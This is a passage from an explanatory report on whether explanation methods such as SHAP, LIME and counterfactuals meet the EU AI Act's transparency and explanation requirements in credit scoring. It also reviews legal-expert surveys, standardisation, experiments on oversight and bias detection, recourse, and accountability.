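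They concluded that an explanation under Article 86 must name all the inputs that influenced the output and no others, be stable and short, and resist manipulation to some degree. It doesn't have to cover the model's full rationale, which fits the article's phrase "main elements" well. The other requirements are interpretation, since Article 86 doesn't mention stability or manipulation.

The researchers took ten methods that at least ten of 30 recent surveys had covered, and rated each from 1 ("not exhibited") to 5 ("fully exhibited") on seven properties. They sorted these properties into three groups: faithfulness, robustness and complexity. A method's score for a group is

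*w = Σ λₛ · rₛ / Σ λₛ*

Here rₛ is the rating for property s divided by five, and λₛ is its legal weight, which is 1 if the provision requires the property, 0.75 if the property is preferable and 0.5 if the provision requires it only partially. The overall score is the average over the groups that matter for the provision. A method of the wrong kind gets zero, as partial dependence plots do for Article 86 because they are global.

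SHAP, for example, got two fives for faithfulness, which gives a score of 1.00. It got fours for stability and resistance to manipulation, so its robustness score is (1 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.8) / 1.5 = 0.80. It got a three for brevity, which gives 0.60. Its overall score is the average of these three scores, 0.80. The paper prints only the best overall scores, but the rest can be calculated from its ratings.

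| Method | What it produces | Faithfulness | Robustness | Brevity | Overall, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | Shares of the output | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Anchors | A short if-then rule | 0.70 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| RuleSHAP | Rules chosen with the help of SHAP | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| CEM | Minimal sufficient or necessary features | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| DiCE | Several different counterfactuals | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
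| RuleFit | Many rules with weights | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| LIME | A simple local formula | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

SHAP also ranked first for Articles 13 and 14 (0.84) and for Article 11 (0.76). The researchers suggest that companies keep SHAP results in the technical file as evidence and condense them into simpler rules or decision trees for readers.

Because the ratings start at 1 and the formula divides them by five, a method with none of the required properties would still score 0.20. A score of 0.80 therefore doesn't mean "80% compliant", although the paper describes the score as "a percentage of regulatory alignment". It also warns that the scores don't prove compliance. On a scale that started at zero, SHAP would get 0.75 and LIME 0.25, so their order would stay the same.

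Averaging the ratings is a bigger problem. Anchors, CEM and DiCE all have the lowest possible rating for stability, which the researchers treat as mandatory under Article 86, yet only SHAP has a clearly higher average. The three methods make up for their instability mostly by being brief or naming only relevant inputs. If the law requires both stability and brevity, a bank can't make up for too little of one with more of the other. A minimum rating for each property would be closer to how legal requirements work, and a minimum of 3 for stability would eliminate all three methods.

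The ratings are the researchers' own judgements, since they changed all of ChatGPT's first estimates. They say the results have meaning only relative to the other methods in the comparison. The rankings stayed the same when they raised and lowered the legal weights by up to 0.2. But they didn't vary the ratings in the same way, and one point less for brevity would move Anchors from second place to fifth.

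SHAP's lead depends on its fives for faithfulness. With threes, it would score 0.67 and fall just behind Anchors. The researchers give the fives only for exact SHAP values, and note that estimates from a sample can be less faithful. Even exact values deserve less confidence than a five suggests. Günther and colleagues proved that, for sufficiently complex models, one person's exact SHAP values may rule out nothing about how the model treats anyone else. In letter B, the zero for time in the job is a poor guide to whether that input mattered, since one more year would have got her the loan.

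The comparison also leaves out interpretable models that make the predictions themselves. It can help a bank that has already chosen a black box, but it can't show whether the bank should have used a points formula instead. It also doesn't rate the explanation an applicant receives, so SHAP would still score 0.80 whether the lender sent a clear letter or an unlabelled chart.

### What legal experts thought of the methods

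State and colleagues asked lawyers instead. They contacted around 30 experts on the GDPR and automated decisions, received nine usable questionnaires and held six follow-up interviews of about half an hour each. Each expert had to imagine being the in-house legal consultant of a bank that had refused a customer a loan. The bank's model, a random forest trained on real credit data from southern Germany, classified 81.5% of cases correctly.

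All nine experts saw a global SHAP chart, which ranks the inputs by their average importance across all customers. Each also saw two of three local explanations: SHAP values for the customer, counterfactuals from DiCE, and rules from LORE. LORE gives one rule that led to the refusal and another that would have led to approval. Every expert judged one customer who was a high risk and one whom the model had wrongly classified as high-risk.

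The experts found the global chart insufficient on its own because it contained nothing about the customer's case. One wrote that it didn't seem possible to "build up a coherent argument" from it. Another suspected the chart was misleading because it seemed to imply that moving money from a savings account to a checking account would improve the customer's chances.

They liked the local explanations better, but none of them was good enough:

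- **DiCE:** Customers could use it to check whether the bank had entered their data correctly. The experts wanted to know how the bank had chosen these counterfactuals, and one couldn't see how they would help anyone assess the risk of discrimination.
- **Local SHAP:** Several experts found the charts confusing and would have preferred plain text. One thought that customers would at least "know where to further inquire", and that they could contest the decision even without understanding the explanation.
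- **LORE:** Opinions ranged from "hardly helpful" to "fairly intelligible". The experts missed information on how changes other than the suggested one would affect the result.

The researchers couldn't say that any of the methods complied with the GDPR. They found that the experts' views on compliance depended closely on whether people could use an explanation to exercise their rights, which is the purpose test. Whether the refusal was correct hardly affected those views. This makes sense, because a bank doesn't know which of its refusals are wrong when it sends them.

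State and colleagues conclude that a combination of global and local explanations is preferable, with text giving the reasons for the decision. The evidence for this is thin. In the questionnaire, the experts preferred local explanations and gave very different answers about how to mix the methods. Two of the six interviewees favoured a combination. Still, the conclusion agrees with the judgment in CK's case, where the Court required an explanation of both the mechanism and the result. Two interviewees also wanted a justification, and one suggested a layered explanation, with a short version that people can click for more detail.

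The researchers advise caution because the sample was small: nine experts, only four of whom saw LORE. No bank customers took part, so the results on comprehension consist of lawyers' guesses about what other people would understand and some admissions about their own understanding. The experts' assigned role as consultants to the bank may also have influenced their answers. They saw no conflict between the bank's interests and the customer's when they filled in the questionnaire, but some did in the interviews, where they could also speak for themselves.

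The results of the two studies don't fully agree. Local SHAP has the highest score for Article 86, but the lawyers were evenly split on whether a customer could use it to contest a decision, and most thought it inadequate for checking whether the decision was lawful and fair. A small majority considered DiCE suitable for contesting a decision. The lawyers' answers show that a high technical score isn't enough to persuade them, but there were too few answers to show that DiCE is better.

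### Who will set the standard in practice

Most providers will probably rely on harmonised standards rather than on either kind of study. The Commission has requested these standards from CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations made up of national standards bodies. According to the Joint Research Centre's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, once the EU's Official Journal has published a standard's reference, the law presumes that systems built to that standard comply with the Act. If there were such a standard on transparency, the software company could follow it instead of arguing from scratch that its scoring model is "sufficiently transparent". A regulator who disagreed would have to show why. Companies may ignore the standards, but then they must demonstrate compliance in some other way.

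The presumption covers only the requirements that a standard addresses. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) calls for standards on Articles 9 to 15, 17 and 43, including technical documentation, instructions for deployers and human oversight, but not on Article 86. A bank therefore cannot defend its letter to the applicant by pointing to a harmonised standard, and the courts will have to decide what explanation she is owed.

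The Commission also asked for "objectively verifiable criteria" where applicable. This favours criteria about documentation and technical properties, which an assessor can check against a list or by rerunning a calculation. It is much harder to write such a criterion for whether an explanation enables an outsider to contest a decision.

The standards missed the Commission's deadline of 31 August 2025. That October, CEN-CENELEC announced in its *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) that a small group of experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts, aiming to have the key standards available by the end of 2026.

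One standard, EN 18286, is ready. It covers the provider's quality management system, and CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) presents it as the first standard in support of the Act. It has been a harmonised standard since 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. Providers can use it to show that they organise their work properly, but complying with it doesn't establish whether a loan officer can interpret a score.

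The draft on human oversight comes closer to that question. DIN, the German standards body, published it in August 2026 and took comments until 7 October. The table of contents in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) includes support for interpreting outputs, interpretation tools and training material for the people who oversee the system. These topics take up about one page of roughly 30, which leaves little room for detailed measures of a good explanation. The table of contents also lists testing for automation bias. That could improve on Article 14, which only requires that overseers be able to remain aware of the bias.

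Less is public about the draft on transparency. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes it as containing terminology, requirements and guidance for organisations that put AI systems on the market. The draft isn't specific to any sector, so it is unlikely to settle the specific requirements for credit scores. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, wrote its *Human oversight guideline* (2025) to help companies until the standards arrive. In December 2025, the guideline still referred to a single draft on logging, transparency and human oversight, which the drafters have since split up. The logging part went out for comment in May 2026, according to iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1*, but no finished transparency standard seems to have appeared by early December.

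An international standard may fill part of the gap. DIN's *Information technology* (2025) lists the final draft of ISO/IEC 12792, a taxonomy of transparency for AI systems. A taxonomy provides common names for the information people might disclose, which is useful for a documentation test, but it doesn't by itself determine how much information is enough. The Commission allows European standards to build on international ones only if the international ones are compatible with the Act's purpose.

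### Should private bodies decide this?

Critics object that standards bodies would be settling a question of rights. How much a provider must reveal about a model affects whether a bank can explain its refusals, and so whether people can contest them. Elected legislators left open how much providers must reveal, and expert committees are now deciding it. Many committee members work for companies with an interest in the outcome.

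They do so largely out of public view. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) notes that all ongoing projects are confidential. A complaint in July 2025 led to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, who investigates EU institutions. In a reply to the complainant that the Ombudsman quotes, the Commission said that the responsible committee shares its minutes and participant list with participants, but that data protection and copyright rule out sharing the minutes widely with the public. In May 2026, the Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026) acknowledged that the Commission had clarified several points, but found that important issues remained, particularly the transparency of the process. *A strategic standardisation for a stronger Single Market*, from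 the EU's advisory committee of employers, unions and civil society (EESC), makes the related demand that standards remain technical tools and not regulate workers' rights.

The standards bodies reply that they don't decide what the law requires. *From Policy to Practice* (2026), a set of CEN-CENELEC training slides, says that legislation sets the goals and voluntary standards show how to reach them. According to its *General FAQ*, the European Commission reviews each standard before publishing a reference to it. Every draft also goes through a public enquiry, and outside organisations can comment. In *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, adamleonsmith counts 17 partner or liaison organisations, including the trade unions' confederation, the consumer organisation ANEC and Equinet, the network of equality bodies. The finished texts are also less secret since the Court of Justice ruled in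 March 2024 that there is an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards.

The distinction between goals and methods works less well for "sufficiently transparent" than for a safety helmet. Everyone knows what a helmet is for, and engineers can work out how hard a blow it must withstand. With "sufficiently transparent", the goal is itself a level of transparency that the law doesn't specify, so whoever writes the measurable version also decides much of the goal.

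The objection goes too far, however, when applied to the applicant's own right. Article 86 is outside the Commission's request, and a bank must still explain a refusal even if its supplier met a standard. In practice, though, if the standard accepted a global ranking of inputs as sufficient, banks could buy compliant systems that don't show which entry lowered a particular applicant's score. The drafters could prevent this by requiring credit-scoring and similar systems to display the recorded inputs and their effect on the output for each case.

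If they don't, the Commission can refuse to publish the standard's reference. It can also write its own "common specifications", and the European Ombudsman has asked whether it would use them to replace deficient standards.

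## Do explanations help people oversee and contest decisions?

Lawyers can only guess from a bank's explanations how loan officers and customers would use them. Experiments can measure this by giving an explanation to some people but not others and comparing their decisions. Researchers have often tested whether explanations help with oversight, less often whether they expose discrimination, and hardly ever whether they help people contest decisions. Most participants were online volunteers with at most a small bonus at stake.

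### Noticing when the model is wrong

Article 14 of the AI Act relies on people who can tell when to disregard a system's output. An explanation might help a loan officer notice that a score is based on something odd. It might also make the score look so well founded that she doesn't check it.

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the selling prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model. Everyone saw the same apartments and predictions. Some also saw the model's formula, with either two or eight inputs, while for others the model was a black box. Any difference in behaviour therefore came from how the researchers presented the model.

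In the first experiment, with 1,250 participants, people who saw the two-input formula were better at predicting what price the model would give an apartment, but they didn't follow its accurate predictions any more closely. The model priced the last two apartments, which had more bathrooms than bedrooms, far too high. People who had seen a formula were less likely to correct these mistakes than people who had seen none.

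The researchers suspected that the formula gave people too much to look at. In a later experiment, participants made their own estimate before they saw the model, and those shown the formula corrected the model's mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. In another, the disadvantage of seeing the formula almost disappeared once a note pointed out the unusual apartments. Without explaining its model, a bank could have its officers form a view of the file before they see the score, and its software could flag unusual applications.

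Experiments since then have found small benefits on average. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined results from 27 articles. To isolate the effect of explanations, Haag compared people who classified cases with an AI prediction alone and people who also had an explanation, 7,706 participants in all. The measure is the standardised mean difference in their accuracy:

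*SMD = (average with explanation − average without) / standard deviation*

| Effect of adding an explanation to an AI prediction | SMD | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All studies | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| Studies with a low risk of bias | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
| Studies with a high risk of bias | 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.45 |
| Feature attributions | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.19 |
| Similar examples | 0.07 | −0.14 to 0.27 |
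| Counterfactuals | −0.02 | −0.26 to 0.21 |

If accuracy follows a bell curve, a standardized mean difference (SMD) of 0.09 means that a randomly chosen person with an explanation does better than one without about 52.5% of the time, compared with 50% if explanations had no effect. People who had both a prediction and an explanation outperformed people with no AI by much more (an SMD of 0.52), so most of the benefit seems to come from the prediction.

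The least careful studies reported the largest gains, and in the most careful ones the effect was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Counterfactuals showed no effect on accuracy, but the interval is wide, and the differences between types of explanation aren't statistically significant. These figures also come from people who used AI advice to decide about a case, so they are weak evidence of whether a counterfactual helps a refused applicant.

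Average accuracy is a poor measure of oversight because it can rise while people catch fewer of a model's mistakes. Suppose a model is right in 90 of 100 cases. Without explanations, a loan officer follows 80% of its correct recommendations and 60% of its wrong ones, so she decides 76 cases correctly and catches four of the model's ten mistakes. With explanations, she trusts the model more and follows 90% of its correct recommendations and 80% of its wrong ones. She then decides 83 cases correctly but catches only two mistakes.

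*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports a similar result in an experiment with explanations written by language models, but without the gain in accuracy. People relied more on the AI when it came with an explanation, and their reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as on right ones. People also took longer to decide when the explanations were persuasive, but they don't seem to have spent the extra time finding errors.

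*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) is more favourable. It measures appropriate reliance, which means following the AI when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. Plain-language explanations raised this by 2.1 percentage points when the AI gave a single overall recommendation, and by 3.8 points when it gave separate advice for each type of input. The paper reports no measurable loss in people's ability to overrule wrong advice. It bases this on a test in which explanations changed people's willingness to follow the AI about equally for right and wrong advice. If explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong, the two effects would differ, so the gain may come from people following the AI more in general.

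### Local and global explanations for overseers

Cau and Spano (2025), in *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all*, compared explanations of single cases with more general ones. They reanalysed the decisions of 242 online volunteers who had judged loan applications or job candidates with an AI's help. When the AI was right, people with feature attributions decided correctly more often. The paper's regression implies that the share of correct decisions rose from about 49% to 59% where the AI reported low confidence, and from 73% to 81% where it reported high confidence. The confidence figure alone made a bigger difference than the type of explanation, and a provider can display that figure without giving any explanation.

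Only the hiring task compared local with global explanations in the usual sense. In the loan task, the supposedly general explanation was an Anchors rule, which also explains a single case. The analysis also had no group without explanations, so it can't show that either kind is better than none.

The cases where the AI was wrong and had low confidence are more relevant to oversight. In those cases, attributions seemed to make people who don't enjoy effortful thinking less likely to copy the mistake, and people who do enjoy it more likely to. This finding rests on 133 decisions. The paper reports copying rates of 11% to 28%, but its regression implies rates well over half in every group of the hiring task. The result is therefore at best a reason to run a larger experiment.

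Global explanations have helped experts with a different task, deciding when to delegate to an AI. In the two experiments reported in *Knowing (Not) to Know*, domain experts made a series of predictions and could hand each one over to an AI. Those who first received an explanation of the AI's overall logic judged their own ability more accurately as a result, and they delegated more often and with better results. This comes close to the understanding of a system's capabilities and limits that Article 14 requires of overseers. But the experts learned when to leave a decision to the AI, and the Act puts at least as much emphasis on overseers knowing when to take a decision back.

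### What recruiters and bankers did with biased advice

The best evidence on professionals comes from the Commission's Joint Research Centre. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues) recruited 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany.

To get applicants whose performance they knew, the researchers had 528 members of the public do sums for five minutes and play a game in which they received a loan and chose how much to repay. They trained random forests to predict who would do well. A "generic" version used gender and nationality, which a "fair" version left out. The generic version strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

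Each professional chose between the two applicants in 12 pairs, either alone or with one of the two versions, and earned more if a chosen applicant had done well. The screen showed a grade, calculated with LIME, for every characteristic of an applicant. This local explanation could make a biased recommendation easy to spot, since a user of the generic version might see two minus signs next to "Female". The researchers also told these users that relying on the system might lead them to discriminate.

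The professionals were as likely to follow the discriminatory system as the fair one. Without AI, they had favoured women. This preference disappeared with the fair system and turned into discrimination against women with the discriminatory one. A fairly weak influence was enough to cause this reversal. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two steps higher, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time.

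Both groups with AI saw the LIME grades, so the experiment can't show what the explanations contributed. Perhaps the women would have done even worse without them. Most participants would also have earned more by always following the system, whichever version they had, so some may have understood that it discriminated and followed it anyway.

The follow-up interviews with 13 participants are consistent with this. Participants put their company's interests above their own view of fairness when the two conflicted, and asked for better guidance on when to overrule an AI. A recruiter who reads "Female: − −" can tell that gender counted against the candidate, but not whether her employer wants her to do anything about it. The power to overrule isn't purely a safeguard, because participants also departed from the fair system's advice partly to suit their own preferences.

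These were real professionals, but the applicants were competing over sums and small payments, and the professionals never learned how their choices turned out. There seems to be no field experiment in which a bank or employer gave explanations to only some of its staff, then counted how many wrong or discriminatory recommendations each group corrected.

### Can people tell that a model discriminates?

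A model can discriminate directly, by using a characteristic such as ethnicity, or through a proxy, an input closely linked to that characteristic. *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) reports that explanations helped people detect direct bias but not bias through proxies. The explanations also tended to make people agree more with the model's biases. In the lender's points formula, years in the current job is a possible proxy, since it may put recent migrants at a disadvantage. A list of SHAP values would show it as just one of three inputs, and a reader would have no reason to think of migrants.

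Local explanations seem to expose unequal treatment better than global ones. In the experiment in *Explaining Models* (2019), people rated the fairness of predictions after reading one of two local or two global explanations. Those given local explanations distinguished more sharply between cases where race had a disparate impact and cases where it had none. The difference was greatest for explanations that showed how changing the inputs would affect the prediction. That is plausible, because an explanation such as "the result would have been different for a white defendant" states the problem directly. However, an applicant normally sees only her own case, whereas the participants saw many.

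An explanation can also distract people from discrimination even when everything in it is true. Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, built a deliberately discriminatory model of who would pass the American bar exam. It predicted that all Black men would fail and everybody else would pass. Because most candidates pass, it was right 93.7% of the time, but predicting a pass for everyone would have been right 94.8% of the time.

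The researchers asked 83 online participants to judge eight candidates using this model. One group saw the candidate's profile, the prediction and a note on who had developed the model. A second group also saw accuracy statistics. A third saw all this plus charts of the candidate's grades and other details, and profiles of similar candidates. All the information was accurate, but almost none of it related to how the model worked.

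The third group agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% in the other two groups. It was also the most satisfied with the explanation and trusted the model more than the first group did. In the first group, 12 of 28 people noted a problem with race or gender, a higher share than in the groups that knew more. Nobody in any group worked out exactly what the model used.

The sample is small, and the groups' ratings didn't differ significantly on three of the four fairness questions. The researchers also deliberately withheld feature attributions, which would have shown that only race and gender counted, so the experiment isn't evidence against SHAP. It does suggest a risk in disclosure by checklist, because a bank could fill a letter with true statements about its data, its model's accuracy and its other customers, and leave the reader more confident but no better informed.

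In experiments like these, "fairness" can mean several things, including how fair people think a model is, whether they can spot a bias and whether their own decisions become less biased. *Explanations as Bias Detectors* (2025) cites Deck et al. (2024) as criticising research on explanations and fairness for using terms inconsistently. This inconsistency matters in practice because a company can give an explanation that makes a model seem fairer but its bias harder to spot.

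Choosing the most faithful explanation method doesn't ensure that the explanations will reveal bias. *Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (2025) tested explanations of models that detect hate speech and found no clear link between how faithful a method was and how well it revealed racial bias. Some methods scored higher on faithfulness than others but were consistently worse at identifying bias.

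Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, go further and argue that post-hoc explanations can never certify that a model reasons fairly. They surveyed more than 300 publications and propose that a fair system should satisfy

*P(E | relevant facts, group a) = P(E | relevant facts, group b)*

People with the same relevant facts should get the same range of explanations, whatever group they belong to. For example, suppose a lender approves two applicants who are identical except for their group, but the model counts one applicant's debts more heavily against her and the other's income more heavily in his favor. Approval statistics would miss this difference because both applicants got the loan.

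The example shows that explanations can reveal discrimination that isn't visible in outcomes. Like counterfactuals, though, they can't rule it out. Equal explanations prove little because, as Popoola and Sheppard point out, observed data can't establish what caused the model's output without further assumptions about cause and effect.

### Do explanations help people contest decisions?

In theory, explanations should help. Yurrita et al. (2023) argue that people need solid arguments to contest a decision meaningfully, and need an explanation to find those arguments. Huang and Grote mention Taylor's concern that algorithmic explanations may overlook the context or miss what really made the difference. Both points are reasonable, but neither is an experimental result.

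The experiments mostly measure only understanding, and many do so by asking people whether they understand. In *Information That Matters* (2024), participants asked the researchers questions about an algorithmic decision system and rated their understanding on a five-point scale before and after getting the answers. The ratings were high overall, but people meant different things by a high understanding. The bar exam experiment is another reason to be cautious about self-reports, because the group most satisfied with its explanation was also the most willing to follow a racist model.

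The apartment experiments tested understanding properly, by asking people to predict the model's output. A loan applicant needs the same skill to work out whether a raise or another year in her job would get her approved. A global explanation worked well if it was short. People who saw the two-input formula did best, but in the first two experiments those who saw all eight inputs and their weights did worst. SCHUFA's new score has twelve criteria, but its customers have a somewhat easier task, because they can take their time adding up points from a table, while the participants had to estimate a price from coefficients.

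Besides understanding the model, an applicant who contests a decision has to notice that something is wrong in her own case, complain and persuade somebody to change it. No published experiment seems to have compared local, global and combined explanations by how many errors people find in their own files or how many appeals they win. The Court of Justice relied on legal reasoning about what a person needs when it required an explanation of both the mechanism and the result. That reasoning may well be right, but nobody has tested it on people whom a bank has refused.

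Laboratory studies would struggle to fill this gap. A real applicant knows at once whether a missed payment cited in the letter is real, but a volunteer playing an invented applicant knows only if the researchers tell her, and telling her does part of the work of finding the error. But the volunteer is paid to read the whole letter, while a real applicant may throw it away.

A lender could test at little cost whether explanations help people contest decisions by sending refused applicants different types of letter at random and recording how many ask for a correction, how many complain and how many get the decision reversed. The number of successful complaints alone would be misleading, because a letter that annoys people may produce more complaints of every kind. The lender would also have to check a random sample of files, including those of people who never complained, to learn how many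 errors went undiscovered with each type of letter.

### Advice that stops working

Unlike contesting a decision, recourse can fail because the model changes. An applicant may need a year or more to follow a bank's advice, and the bank may have updated its model by then. Earlier studies found that such updates can make advice worthless, even when a company retrains its model on the same data. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema et al., 2025) shows that the advice itself can cause the model to change.

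They imagine an employer whose model has learned that good programmers tend to have a master's degree or to be active on GitHub, a website where people publish code. The employer advises rejected candidates to become more active there, and many of them install a tool that posts something every day. Activity on GitHub soon no longer distinguishes good programmers from bad ones. The updated model stops using it, and the employer rejects the same candidates again.

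Studying for a degree makes people better programmers, while GitHub activity is only a sign that they already are. An ordinary counterfactual explanation does not account for this difference, because it identifies only the smallest change that would produce a favourable output from the model.

König and colleagues recommend a method that asks for an actual improvement instead:

*minimise c(x, a) so that P(qualified after action a | x) ≥ t*

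Here x is the applicant's file, a is an action she could take, c is the effort it would take, and t is the chance of success that the advice should give her. This method recommends only actions that affect the qualification itself.

The researchers simulated both methods on five artificial datasets and on a model of college admissions fitted to real grades. They let rejected applicants follow the advice, retrained the model and counted how many it accepted. In the admissions example, the retrained model accepted nearly 80% fewer of the people who had followed ordinary counterfactuals than the original model did. A method that accounts for how one change leads to others, but still aims only to change the model's output, did as badly. Acceptances under the improvement method stayed the same on every dataset.

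These figures illustrate a possible outcome and don't predict results at a bank. The researchers set the costs so that changing a mere sign was always the more attractive option, and many real applicants would ignore the advice or fail to carry it out. The improvement method also requires knowing what causes people to repay their loans, which a lender rarely does.

Even advice that makes people better qualified can defeat itself. In another of the paper's examples, half of all applicants have a degree, and the employer accepts any group in which at least 50% are qualified. Among those with a degree, 55% are. The employer rejects the weakest applicants without a degree and advises them to get one. All of them do, but only 18% of them become qualified, because they lack a degree of independence that the model can't observe. Suppose these people make up a fifth of the data for the next model:

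| Applicants with a degree | Share of the group | Qualified |
|---|---|---|
| Had one from the start | 67% | 55% |
| Earned one on the employer's advice | 33% | 18% |
| Both together | 100% | 43% |

The new model can't distinguish among applicants with a degree, and only 43% of them are qualified, so it rejects them all. That includes people who had a degree from the start and whom the old model would have accepted. König and colleagues prove that this can't happen under certain assumptions about how causes combine, and it didn't happen in their simulations, but an applicant can't know whether her case meets those assumptions.

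The explanation card advised a refused borrower to open a savings account with 100 Deutschmarks, and this advice looks vulnerable to the same effect. Careful people may well be more likely to have such an account, but opening one with a token sum hardly makes anyone more careful. If thousands of applicants followed the advice, having an account would soon stop helping the bank identify careful borrowers. Correcting a false record doesn't carry this risk, because it makes the bank's data more accurate.

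If a bank promised to lend to applicants who followed its advice, it would have to lend to some people whom its new model rates as bad risks. That would give it a good reason to recommend only changes that make repayment more likely.

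## Does accountability need explanations, or something else?

Much of the research on algorithms takes its definition of accountability from the political scientist Mark Bovens. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, he defines it as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* treats these as three successive steps.

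An explanation belongs to the first step. If a bank tells an applicant exactly why it refused her, but nobody can make the bank change anything, it is transparent but not accountable. *AI Transparency in Trustworthy AI* (Söderlund, 2025) likewise treats transparency as a means that may or may not lead to accountability.

The forum is harder to identify. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) argues that people harmed by blameworthy action are nearly always entitled to join the forum and demand explanations. An applicant wrongly refused a loan would therefore belong to it, but she would need a court or a regulator to fine the bank or order it to lend. *A relationship and not a thing* (2022) distinguishes the forum from the wider public and notes that courts often settle disputes over harm.

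Explanations can still matter indirectly. Söderlund cites Albert Meijer's idea that informed citizens can act as a "fire alarm" for the bodies that do have power. Other information can also alert those bodies. *Accountability Capture* (2025) points out that any record can support accountability if it helps someone give an account to a forum. A table of refusals by ethnic group is such a record, even though it doesn't explain any individual decision.

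### A lender whose letters are all true

Suppose the invented lender tested its points formula before using it. It lent to 1,000 people from the ethnic majority and 1,000 from a minority, regardless of their scores, and recorded whom the formula would have refused.

| | Majority | Minority |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Repaid the loan | 900 | 900 |
| Formula would refuse | 200 | 400 |
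| Would be refused, but repaid | 140 | 330 |
| Defaults among those the formula would approve | 40 of 800 (5%) | 30 of 600 (5%) |

The two groups repay equally often, but the formula refuses minority applicants twice as often. Many of them are recent migrants, who lose points for their short time in the job. The lender now uses the formula and explains every refusal correctly.

A minority applicant learns from her refusal letter that she would have got the loan if she had worked a third year in her job. The explanation is true and her file contains no errors, but the letter doesn't compare her with anyone from the majority. Even if all the refused minority applicants pooled their letters, they couldn't compare refusal rates without knowing how many people from the majority had applied and how many of those the lender had refused.

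If the lender publishes the formula, someone who knows about migrants' working lives might suspect a problem but couldn't calculate its size. Publication still has some value for accountability, because it gives people a rule to challenge. According to MINT Research's *Legitimacy, Authority, Democracy, Explanation*, the philosopher Seth Lazar argues that people must be able to know about governing power and challenge it if necessary.

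An auditor with the table can find the disparity without seeing the formula. To check whether it could be chance, she would compare the gap between the two refusal rates, p₁ and p₂, with its standard error:

*SE = √[ p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ ]*

With 1,000 people in each group, the standard error is 2 percentage points, so a gap of 20 points is almost certainly real. With only 20 people in each group, the standard error is 14 points, and the same gap could easily be chance. A small lender might therefore discriminate for years before anyone could prove it from the lender's own figures.

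The audit doesn't show what causes the disparity. The auditor needs the formula to find the cause. She could replace years in the current job with total years of work, recalculate the scores and see whether the gap closes. The audit also doesn't help a refused applicant find out whether she is one of the many who would have repaid.

### What an explanation does for the person who gets it

*The Right to Explanation*, by the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh, is one of the fullest defences of individual explanations. One of its examples is IMPACT, a system that Washington, D.C., introduced in 2009 to evaluate teachers. Some teachers lost their jobs because of its results and could find nobody to explain why.

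Vredenburgh bases the right to explanation on an interest in "informed self-advocacy". People need to be able to present their interests to decision-makers, plan their lives under the rules, and hold decision-makers to account for mistakes and unfairness. The argument applies to powerful institutions that people can't realistically avoid, including private ones that distribute important goods. Banks seem to qualify, since few people can buy a home without credit. A right also has to be necessary to protect this interest, and the burdens it imposes have to be tolerable.

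Others, including the law professor Margot Kaminski, have discussed another argument, based on dignity. Someone whose bank makes a decision about her finances without giving reasons may feel that it has treated her like an object. This argument holds even if the explanation changes nothing. But Metikoš cites research showing that people can value a fair procedure even when it doesn't affect the result, and warns that this leaves them open to manipulation.

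In *No right to an explanation*, Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) reply that there is no such right for most decisions. They argue that an explanation is usually unnecessary, impossible to obtain or not the best way to secure what people need. They accept that sometimes only an explanation would catch an unjustified decision, but consider these cases too rare and scattered to support a right.

Rarity seems a weak objection. Most court judgments are probably correct, but people value the right to appeal because some are wrong. An applicant with a false missed payment in her file needs to know that it affected the decision, and a regulator who examines averages is unlikely to find the error. Karlan and Kugelberg's other objection, that something else may work better, is stronger for the lender above. The minority applicant can use her letter to plan, but it gives her no evidence of unfairness.

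Vredenburgh's proposal would partly meet this objection. It calls for explanations of the rules and of causes across a whole population, and for experts to provide them free of charge. An expert with access to the lender's figures might tell the applicant that the points it gave for time in a job were excluding people like her who repay their loans. But to find this out, the expert would have to do much of the auditor's work.

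### Leaving oversight to the authorities

Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale doubted in an influential 2017 article that a right to an explanation was the remedy people needed, since most have neither the time nor the expertise to use it. In MediaLaws' *The AI Act's Right to Explanation*, Simona Demková quotes their warning that hype about the right might make further legal solutions seem unnecessary.

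Söderlund argues that transparency towards authorities is crucial to enforcement, while accepting that transparency towards individuals remains relevant. Individuals can't check what a company tells them, and they can't reasonably be expected to understand how a system affects society. Authorities can examine information that companies protect as trade secrets, inspect premises and impose penalties.

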